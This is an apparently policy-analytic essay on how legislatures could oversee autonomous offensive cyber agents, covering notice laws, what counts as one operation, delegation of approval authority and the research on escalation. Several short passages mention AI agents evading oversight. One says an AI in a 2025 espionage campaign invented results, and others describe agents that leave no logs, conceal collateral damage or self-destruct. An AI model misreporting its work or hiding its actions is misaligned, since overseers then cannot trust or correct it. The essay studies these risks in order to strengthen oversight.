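Under one proposal, a government would have to send a notice within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous offensive cyber system that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had reviewed the decision and judged the expected harm proportionate, and it would describe the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee receiving it could question the reviewers in private and publish a redacted summary. The proposal raises the question of which bodies could receive such a notice.

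Five of the six bodies have some access to secrets and can meet in private, but Malik and colleagues found that the laws granting this access often prevent a committee from examining a current operation. They concluded that at most one of the six, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the proposed notice. The table gives their reading of the laws, including Canada's, which they discussed but did not score.

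| Country | Oversight body | Main obstacle to the proposed notice |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Intelligence and Security Committee | It may examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is not still under way |
| Australia | Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | It may not review particular operations, whether past, current or planned |
| France | Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | It cannot see current operations or the government's instructions for them |
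| Germany | Parliamentary Oversight Panel | It oversees three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India | Standing Committee on Defence | It has no legal right to classified briefings |
| United States | House and Senate intelligence committees | Their advance notice covers covert action but not military operations |
| Canada | National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | A minister may block review of a current operation if it would do harm, but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends |

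Malik and colleagues think these bars were part of a political bargain in which legislators promised not to interfere with operations in progress and governments shared secrets more willingly in return. Following Canada's model would keep much of that bargain. A minister could postpone the committee's review during an operation, but the committee would already hold the record and could examine it afterwards.

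The finding depends on how one reads the laws. A ban on reviewing an operation may not prevent a committee from hearing about it, so some governments might be able to send a notice that the committee could keep but not yet investigate. The researchers also assigned the scores themselves and checked them by having a language model code the same laws in three separate runs. The runs largely agreed with one another and also found exactly one eligible body, but matched the researchers' scores exactly in only 53 per cent of cases. Runs of one model can share a mistake, so this check provides weaker support than three independent lawyers would.

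Malik and colleagues also overlook two provisions of American law. Sections 395 and 396, which come immediately after the section they cite, require 48-hour notices to Congress for sensitive cyber operations and cyber weapons. They say Congress receives such notice after certain other sensitive military operations, such as raids to kill or capture a particular person, but gets only quarterly briefings on cyber operations. They conclude that no committee sees a record of an individual deployment. The defence committees are better informed than this comparison suggests, though they normally hear after the event.

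The proposed 72-hour deadline would not always give a legislature advance notice. If a government precleared an agent in January and used it in June, the committee would have months to ask questions. But if a minister authorised an agent during a crisis, the agent could finish its operation long before the notice was due.

### What counts as one operation

The 48-hour deadline in section 395 is counted from the end of an operation, but the section does not specify whether an operation is a whole campaign, an attack on one server or a single command. A human team usually has a plan with a beginning and an end, but an agent may take thousands of actions under one order and keep going for months.

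Suppose a foreign government ran the Redfern botnet, so that section 395 could apply. The agent takes 10,000 actions over 30 days, and 200 of them change something on a target. If the Pentagon treats all the actions as one operation, the committees may receive a single notice on day 32. If it treats each change as an operation, they could receive 200 notices, or nearly seven a day, and their staff would probably stop reading them closely.

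Whether planners rate the risk of detection for each server or for the whole operation can also affect whether the law requires a notice. Suppose the agent disables 50 servers and has a 2 per cent chance of detection on each, independently of the others. A planner might reasonably rate the risk for any one server as low. But the chance of detection on at least one server is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. Rating the servers separately could mean that Congress is not told about an operation that was more likely than not to be detected.

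The covert action statute suggests a better approach. The intelligence committees hear about a programme before it starts and again whenever it changes significantly. In deciding what to report, the president must consider the risk to life, any expansion of authority, and the likely damage to diplomatic relations if the activity leaked. For an autonomous agent, Congress could require a notice when officials approve it and another whenever it enters a new country, breaks its limits or starts running on a different model.

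Section 395 already requires the Secretary to give the defence committees written procedures for the notices and to tell them of any change at least 14 days in advance. The committees could press the Pentagon to state in those procedures what counts as an operation, without waiting for a new law.

Even a clear definition would not solve the problem of speed. Deeks warns that a conflict between two countries could escalate considerably within 48 hours, especially if both used autonomous systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time in the British test was 15.4 hours. An agent that fast could break into three more networks, one after another, before the notice about the first was due.

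Notices to the committees about weapons raise a similar problem. Military lawyers review a particular capability, but the agents planned for ECHOTRIBBLE would build a separate version of themselves for each kind of device. The committees would need to know whether the lawyers had approved one program or everything the program might write.

### Whether anyone can understand the records

Committees can ask useful questions after an operation only if someone knows what the software did. Deeks expects this to be harder to investigate than a conventional attack. Investigators would have to reconstruct an exchange between machines and explain it to non-programmers. Journalists could not visit a battlefield or interview soldiers who had seen what happened. Machine-learning systems can also be "black boxes", whose choices even experts cannot easily explain.

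Officials can mislead their overseers without meaning to. In 2013, the US Director of National Intelligence released documents about the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, which had broken a court's rules. The director blamed much of the trouble on the complexity of the technology and the lack of a shared understanding of it across the NSA. As a result, the government unintentionally gave the court inaccurate descriptions of the programme. Honest officials briefing a legislature on an autonomous agent could misinform it in the same way.

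Deeks suggests that legislatures should require software whose decisions people can interpret. She thinks a transparent algorithm might even be easier to audit than a human decision-maker. Today's agents, many of which run on large language models, would find it hard to meet that requirement. A log may list every command an agent sent but not why it chose one server over another. A committee shouldn't rely on the agent's own account either, since the AI in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 sometimes invented results. Investigators would need a separate log like the one in the Redfern clearance.

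An agent that communicates as little as possible and then destroys itself may leave no such log. This would also weaken section 395, which covers operations that turn out to have caused medium or high collateral effects. If an agent disrupted a water utility on the way to its target and never reported it, the Pentagon might not know that it had to notify Congress.

### Proposals and objections

Deeks wants legislatures to act before their militaries use autonomous tools widely, because nobody will have time to consult legislators once an agent is operating. Legislatures could decide whether to accept such tools and then set limits in law. They could also require regular reports on which autonomous systems the military has and what effects those systems can produce. Deeks adds that legislators should ask where operators have already gained access to foreign networks in preparation for future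 attacks. A committee could use the answer to judge where a conflict might begin.

She also proposes sending the 48-hour reports under section 1642 to the intelligence and foreign affairs committees, and requiring them for operations against any country. Section 395 already covers sensitive operations against any country, so adding the committees would make more difference than adding countries. Foreign ministries could report on the diplomatic consequences, but the military would have to tell them what had happened.

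Deeks is more cautious about changing the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that requires presidents to consult Congress and report when they send troops into hostilities. The resolution would not apply to most cyber operations. One scholar suggested requiring notice whenever a military capability violates another country's sovereignty, but Deeks thinks this requirement might cover too many operations. A president would also probably veto the change.

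The executive's main objection is that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and a leak before an operation could ruin it. This is a stronger argument against advance notice than against a report two days later. Yet presidents already give advance notice of covert actions, which are among the government's most sensitive activities. Malik and colleagues answer that a notice could describe the targets and confirm that reviews took place without including the underlying intelligence.

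Such a brief notice might become a formality, so Malik and colleagues want committees to question the people who conducted the reviews. One official can easily write a misleading summary, but several witnesses would struggle to keep a false story consistent. Malik and colleagues concede that nobody has tested this directly in secret oversight. They also acknowledge an older theory that legislators prefer to wait for complaints because routine inspection takes so much work. Secret cyber operations may not produce complaints, because patients at a Warsaw hospital, for example, would not know that an American agent had caused their cancelled appointments.

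A second objection is that legislators lack the expertise to judge what they hear. Deeks largely agrees. She cites a 2016 Senate bill on access to encrypted data that critics thought reflected a flawed understanding of encryption. Money is part of the problem. Hungary's parliamentary defence committee had a budget of €4,000 in 2004, too little to pay for much technical advice.

Her remedies include machine-learning courses for committee staff and invitations to watch the military test its systems. She notes that others have suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to give Congress scientific advice. She also supports the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's idea of a dedicated cyber committee in each chamber. A legislature that still doubted its abilities could appoint independent experts with security clearances to examine autonomous operations and report to it.

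These two objections partly conflict. Limiting a notice to eight congressional leaders protects secrecy, but those leaders have little time and may not understand the software. Adding technical staff helps them ask better questions but increases the risk of a leak. A small group of cleared experts seems the best compromise, provided its members can see the agent's logs and test results as well as the Pentagon's summary.

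### The latest defence acts

Congress normally changes these reporting duties through its annual defence act. President Trump signed the act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to AFCEA's *FY26 NDAA Highlights Cybersecurity*. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the main cyber measures, and none of them changes the four military reporting sections. One measure creates a Pentagon team to set standards for testing and assessing AI models. Committees could ask for the team's results when they question officials about an agent.

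Proposals for the following year dealt more directly with autonomous systems. A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would set up a programme to report and track AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. It would also require new policies on autonomous weapons, including rules for making them auditable. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new Under Secretary of Defense for Cyber, Information, and Networks. That could change which official knows most about these operations, but section 484 assigns the quarterly briefings to the Under Secretary for Policy.

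On 8 December 2026, the House committee published the final text of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Any changes the bill makes to the reporting duties will take effect only if it becomes law.

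## Is faster authority for the military enough?

In August 2018, President Trump responded to slow reviews of cyber operations mainly by letting the Secretary of Defense decide on more of the operations. Jensen and Work published their objection soon afterwards. Both taught at Marine Corps University, and Jensen was an Army Reserve officer. They agreed that the old process was too slow, but they feared that the government would speed it up by leaving out people whose knowledge it needed.

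### The case against speed alone

PPD-20 gave diplomats, investigators, spies and soldiers a say in each risky operation. Jensen and Work thought it also caused delays, left the decision process unclear and gave no one the job of settling disputes between working-level officials. It probably left the government with fewer options in a crisis.

Jensen and Work describe the change of rules with two terms from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. Under objective control, civilians set the goals and a professional military decides how to reach them. Under subjective control, civilians direct the military's work closely. Jensen and Work class PPD-20 as subjective control and its replacement as objective control, because the new rules seemed to reflect trust in a professional cyber force to protect the country without constant supervision.

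These labels exaggerate the difference. Huntington regarded both as forms of civilian control, and under NSPM-13 the president still sets limits on what the Secretary may approve. Jensen and Work had to rely on press reports, including one that claimed cyberattacks would no longer need high-level approval or discussion between agencies.

They worry most about soldiers planning alone. They cite Risa Brooks, a scholar of civil-military relations, who found that isolated military organisations tend to guard information so that they can bargain for more resources. They also cite Jack Snyder's work on the war plans of 1914, which found that insular armies developed a "cult of the offensive". To protect their independence, these armies exaggerated what an attack would achieve. Small groups that plan in secret are also prone to overconfidence, and once they start working out how to carry out a plan,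 they become less open to evidence against it.

Jensen and Work add that cyber operations seldom change a rival government's behaviour by themselves. The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme combined sabotage and spying with sanctions, military pressure and the promise of future trade. Cyber Command controls few of those tools, so a plan it writes alone will probably leave most of them out.

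An imaginary crisis illustrates the danger. Hackers who appear to be Russian try to break into American critical infrastructure during a large Russian military exercise, and nobody can tell whether they are spying or preparing an attack. A military free to act on its own assumes an attack is coming and strikes back at the source, and perhaps at Russian command systems. At best, this increases tension and exposes several American spying operations. At worst, Russia takes it for the start of a war, as some people think the Soviet Union nearly did during Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise.

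In the version Jensen and Work prefer, Cyber Command uses a response that the agencies approved in advance. Diplomats protest to Moscow, the Treasury warns of sanctions, and another team alerts allies and industry. The planners have already consulted NATO and the National Security Council about when to go further if the intrusions continue.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because it assumes that delegation is reckless and preclearance is well run. A Secretary of Defense with delegated authority could decide to wait, and an interagency committee could misread Russia's intentions.

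Jensen and Work conclude that a good policy takes more than "expediting authorities at the expense of interagency coordination", and that speed should not weaken civilian oversight either. They would still let leaders delegate the power to launch a precleared response. They also draw on agency theory, which compares the military to an employee who knows more about the job than the employer does. On that view, civilians need not approve every action, but they must be able to see what the military does and punish it for breaking the rules. Jensen and Work object much less to delegation than to planning that excludes the other departments.

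### The case for delegation

Gary Corn, Cyber Command's former general counsel, defended the 2018 change in *National Security Decision-Making in the Age of Technology* (2021). His starting point is that failing to decide is itself a decision. If officials argue for a month about whether to stop hackers who are copying a company's files, they have in effect let the copying continue. Corn accepts that doing nothing is sometimes best, but he wants someone to choose it deliberately, after comparing the risks of acting and waiting.

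Corn also thinks a process can become an end in itself. He quotes Brigadier General Alexus Grynkewich of the Joint Staff, who said that under PPD-20 "anyone could stop the process at any point". An agency could stall without having to win the argument, and nobody would blame it if the delay let an attack succeed. Corn calls this "a design flaw".

His main example is a long legal dispute over covert action. By long-standing policy, only the CIA carries out covert action, and officials often argued that secret military cyber operations might fall into that category. Corn suspects that some of them were using the law to fight over agency roles. When Congress settled the matter in 2018 by classing such operations as traditional military activity, a congressional report criticized the executive branch for having "squandered years in interagency deliberations". The deliberations did cause delay,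 but the law was also unclear. A deadline would not have clarified it, though it might have sent the question to Congress sooner.

Technology can slow officials down as well as speed them up. Better sensors and analysis produce more information, and cautious officials can always wait for a little more. Modern communications also make it tempting for the White House to manage distant operations in detail, a habit that American officers call the "long screwdriver".

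Corn would give each decision to the official best placed to make it and hold that official accountable for the result. Agencies with relevant knowledge or a stake in the outcome would still take part in a review meant to inform that official. According to Corn, NSPM-13 works roughly this way, with the official who holds the delegated authority running the coordination instead of the National Security Council. If so, Jensen and Work overestimated how much consultation the new rules would remove. But this arrangement also lets the department that wants to act decide how to hear objections. Corn concedes that the memorandum's classification makes it hard to judge whether it strikes the right balance.

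There is also a democratic argument for delegation. A president who delegates authority is exercising civilian control, and the Secretary of Defense who receives it is a Senate-confirmed civilian. Letting an unelected State Department official block an operation that the president wants does not obviously make the government more democratic. A government can have a lot of interagency review and little civilian oversight, or the reverse.

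This argument holds only if the president keeps control of what he delegates. If he names an adversary, limits the damage allowed, reads the reports and can withdraw the authority, he still directs the operations in an important sense. If he tells a commander to do whatever is necessary and asks for no reports, he has lawfully given up most of his control. Autonomous software can weaken his control further, because the Secretary may approve an agent without knowing what it will do.

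Corn's evidence that delay does harm is weaker than his argument. He draws lessons from the SolarWinds breach, the Microsoft Exchange hack and the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. All three came to light in 2020 or 2021, when the Pentagon already had its delegated authority. He does not attribute them to any single cause, and they support the case for better defences at home at least as well.

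### Does planning alone make plans worse?

Snyder's history shows that isolated planners can make disastrous mistakes, but not how often they do. The armies of 1914 are famous because their plans failed so badly. A fair test would also include military plans that few outsiders saw and that worked.

*Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser, 2004) was the first quantitative test of the belief that officers are more cautious than civilians about using force. Sechser found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start militarised conflicts than states under civilian control. He suggests that the caution American officers often show may come from civilian oversight, in which case removing the oversight could also remove the caution.

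However, generals who run a country are very different from a cyber command that answers to a civilian Secretary. Military governments may also arise more often in countries with hostile neighbours, and those countries would get into more conflicts whoever governed them. The study is a reason to doubt that soldiers are naturally restrained, but it does not show that Cyber Command plans badly.

Using data on government bureaucracies around the world from 1946 to 2015, the political scientist Tyler Jost found that leaders handled international crises better when they had organised their advisers so that agencies could check one another's information. He illustrates this with China's decisions before its 1979 war with Vietnam.

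Jost's book, *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), explains why many leaders still prefer to consult fewer people. An inclusive system gives leaders better information, but it also gives the bureaucracy more power to hurt them politically. A president might therefore cut departments out of a review to avoid leaks and embarrassment, and tell the public that the purpose was speed.

These findings concern decisions to begin an international crisis, which are much bigger than a decision to wipe a rented server, but the mechanism should still apply. The military will make a better decision about the server if the FBI can tell it that agents are copying the contents. The benefit comes from that information, which the FBI can supply without having a veto. Jost's work is therefore evidence for consulting widely, but it gives little support to requiring every agency to agree.

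None of these studies compares cyber plans that officers wrote alone with plans that several agencies wrote together. Jensen and Work's premise is plausible, but it rests on evidence from other kinds of decisions. If they are right, autonomous software would make the problem worse, because an agent that starts from a false assumption may repeat the mistake on every machine it reaches, while a human team may notice it halfway through.

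### Do cyber operations escalate?

An exchange escalates when one side responds with something more severe than it suffered, or moves from cyberattacks to physical ones. Jensen and Work feared that escalation would be more likely if the military planned in isolation. Most research, including Jensen's own, finds that escalation is rare.

The Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), by Valeriano and Jensen, covers 272 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Each was a campaign that could include thousands of incidents. Only 89, or about 33 per cent, led to a cyber response from the victim within a year. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website or briefly flooding it with traffic. Another 25 were American counterattacks after repeated Russian and Chinese intrusions. No response scored above 6 on a severity scale on which levels 7 to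 10 meant lasting national damage and deaths.

Valeriano and Jensen suggest that a cyber operation can even calm a crisis, because it gives an angry government a less dangerous response than using force. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane, a wave of traffic hit Turkish state-owned banks and government websites, but Russia did not strike Turkish bases with missiles. Otto reports that in September 2026 Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, similarly described cyber operations as options that leaders can try before they turn to conventional weapons.

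The data have important gaps. They include only operations that became public, and they count only cyber responses, so a victim that replied with sanctions appears not to have retaliated. They also end two years before the United States loosened its rules.

*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, describes wargames and a survey of 800 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. About 52 per cent of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18 per cent wanted an escalatory offensive response. In the wargames, participants playing China's leaders generally preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

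That suggests most people's first instinct is restraint, but members of the public answering a survey do not face the pressures of a real crisis. If each of a president's advisers had the same 18 per cent chance of wanting to escalate, a group of six would be more likely than not to include at least one who did.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a larger wargame that revealed a danger the survey could not. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. The researchers varied whether a team had a secret way into the rival's nuclear command network and whether its own network had a weakness. Players went through two separate crises, one more intense than the other.

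Teams that knew their own network was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Teams with a way into the rival's network were the greater danger, because they became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Some vulnerable teams tried to protect themselves by letting lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons or by relying on automation to launch them. This made it harder for an enemy to prevent a launch but increased the risk of an accidental one.

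These results complicate both sides' arguments. The players acted as cabinets, and putting people with different roles in one room did not prevent overconfidence. Schneider and colleagues did not compare the cabinets with teams of officers, so they cannot say whether officers would have done worse. The cabinets' use of delegation and automation also suggests that people under pressure may hand over decisions before thinking through the risks.

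The incident data, the survey and the wargame do not test what happens when autonomous cyber systems respond to each other. The automation in the wargame was for launching nuclear weapons, and people still chose whether to use it. In the survey, people had time to think before they chose restraint. An agent that counterattacks within seconds removes that time. Deeks therefore worries that autonomous cyber tools could bring states to the edge of armed conflict without warning, although she notes that very few known cyber operations have done enough damage to count as a use of force.

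Autonomous systems could also be more restrained than people. An agent that can only block an attacker's connection will not retaliate out of anger or to impress voters. Whether autonomy makes escalation more likely probably depends more on what an agent's makers allow it to do than on how fast it acts.

The number of operations also matters, because a record that is reassuring for a few careful operations may be much less so for many quick ones. None of the 272 operations in Valeriano and Jensen's data led to a cyber response of the most severe kind. If each operation had the same independent chance of leading to one, that chance could still have been as high as about 1.1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, though it may be close to zero. If agents enabled a country to run 100 such operations a year, a 1 per cent risk in each would mean a 63 per cent chance of at least one severe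 response each year.

### Can a president take the authority back?

A president can legally withdraw delegated authority by signing a new memorandum, as Trump did to end PPD-20, but doing so seems to be harder politically. When the Biden administration tried in 2022, the Pentagon kept most of its authority, although the other departments won some concessions.

One attempt is not much evidence. The authority may have survived because it worked, as Corn would expect, or because the department that held it was strong enough to protect it, or for both reasons. A president who restores stricter review also takes a political risk, because critics will blame the review for the next attack that the military fails to stop, while hardly anyone will notice if it prevents a quarrel with Germany.

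Delegation can also become a model for other programmes. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* finds that the August 2026 rules for private companies resemble NSPM-13's review and approval process in many respects.

Funding decisions make the change harder to reverse. A law that Trump signed in July 2025 provided $1 billion over four years for offensive cyber operations, mostly for the military command responsible for the Indo-Pacific, according to IBTimes UK's *'Hack Back'*. The same law cut about $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defence. A later president could restore the old approval rules in a day, but rebuilding the civilian offices that had made those reviews useful would take much longer.

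### Would more operations help at any speed?

Some critics doubt that more offensive cyber operations would make the United States safer, however quickly officials approved them. They think people arguing over approval are overlooking this bigger problem.

Valeriano and Jensen found that only 11 of the 272 operations, or 4 per cent, appeared to win even a temporary political concession. In all 11, the government had also used other tools, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats. Valeriano and Jensen call it a dangerous myth that attack is an easy way to stop rival states from hacking America.

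Their other objection is that rivals could misread a more aggressive policy. Cyber Command might enter a Russian network only to watch for attacks and stop them early, but Russia cannot know that. It may see the intrusion as preparation for an attack and prepare one of its own, leaving both countries less safe. Trump seems to have had a similar fear. The journalist Bob Woodward reports that when an adviser urged Trump to use cyber operations along with economic pressure, he complained that they would get him into a war.

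This warning is in some tension with Valeriano and Jensen's own finding that escalation was rare. They reconcile the two by arguing that states, especially the United States, had been careful, and that a more aggressive policy could end that restraint. This may be right, but data that stop in 2016 cannot confirm it. Corn notes that by 2021 Cyber Command had acknowledged dozens of operations against foreign cyber and influence threats, and he does not mention any that led to escalation. However, Corn supports the policy, and much of the record is secret.

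The 4 per cent figure also weakens the case for offensive operations less than it first appears to, because an operation can succeed without changing a government's policy. If Cyber Command takes a troll farm offline on election day, voters benefit even if Russia concedes nothing. Judging such operations requires knowing how long the disruption lasted and what each side spent or lost, which the figures on concessions do not show.

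Valeriano and Jensen would rather spend the effort on defence. They want the United States to fix weaknesses in its networks, share intelligence with allies and companies, and plant false files that lure intruders into revealing their methods. They would still allow limited counterattacks after an intrusion. These also need approval, sometimes quickly, so a policy of restraint would reduce the number of urgent decisions but not eliminate them.

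Wilde (2022) makes a related argument in *Cyber as statecraft, not war*, that the Pentagon should be "an adjunct, not a centerpiece" of American cyber policy. He wrote the paper for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more limited use of American military power. He notes that Russia's cyber operations during its 2022 invasion of Ukraine achieved much less than many people had expected. He thinks the most persistent threats are spying, disruption and crime, which police, diplomats and companies are often better placed than the military to handle.

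Wilde's figures show how uneven the resources were. In fiscal 2022, the Pentagon's cyber-related budget, even excluding classified spending, was larger than all the civilian departments' combined. Congress's new White House office for coordinating cyber policy had few formal powers and a budget of only $250,000. If civilian agencies lack the money to act, the government may choose the military for the poor reason that nobody else is available.

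AI has weakened one of the arguments for restraint. *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* maintains that defenders have an advantage because damaging a network takes skill. Skilled labour was a large part of what made attacks expensive, and its price has fallen sharply. In the British test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-secured network for a median of $168. The network had no active defenders, so attackers may not have the advantage everywhere. Cheaper attacks are also a reason to strengthen defences, so the fall in price does not clearly favour more offensive operations.

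American policy has been moving away from restraint. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had previewed a plan emphasising offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. If Valeriano, Jensen and Wilde are right, faster approval would mainly help the military carry out more offensive operations that bring little security.

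### Three different claims about speed

People who say that the military needs faster authority may mean that review should be quicker, that fewer agencies should take part, or that the military should decide alone. A government can accept any one of these without the others. For example, it could consult six agencies and give them two hours to reply, or consult two and give them a month.

| Claim | Arguments for it | Arguments against it |
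|---|---|---|
| Review should be quicker | Harm continues while officials wait; agencies can win by stalling; AI is shortening the other stages of an operation | Agencies may miss a conflict if they have too little time to look |
| Fewer agencies should take part | Fewer people can leak the plan; there are fewer objections to settle | An excluded agency may be the only one that knows about an informant or a promise to an ally |
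| The military should decide alone | Operators know their tools and targets best; one commander can act faster than a group | Isolated planners may be overconfident; other departments bear some of the losses and control most of the other tools |

Corn supports quicker review, as do Jensen and Work. Corn complains that agencies block operations without answering for the result. This is a reason to take away their vetoes and name one person who must decide, but not to consult fewer agencies. The State Department could still give its opinion by a deadline, and the Secretary of Defense could then overrule it.

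The best reason to consult fewer agencies is secrecy, which Corn hardly discusses. Secrecy matters most for operations that a single leak would ruin, and much less for routine action against a criminal botnet, where the agencies may know more about the servers than the military does.

None of these papers argues that the military should decide everything alone. The democratic case for delegation does not support that either, because it depends on an elected president setting the limits and a civilian Secretary working within them. Operators have the best claim to make small technical choices, such as which of two tools to use on a server that officials have already approved, but that does not mean they should choose which country's servers to enter.

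The fastest cyber threats do not justify letting the military decide alone, because no person can make decisions that quickly. Corn expects exchanges between automated cyber tools to take nanoseconds, and he mentions a DARPA project to build autonomous software that fights botnets. Someone has to decide in advance what such software may do, and months before an attack there is time to consult the State Department and the FBI. Speed is a reason to favour the military only when a commander has time to decide but not to consult the other departments.
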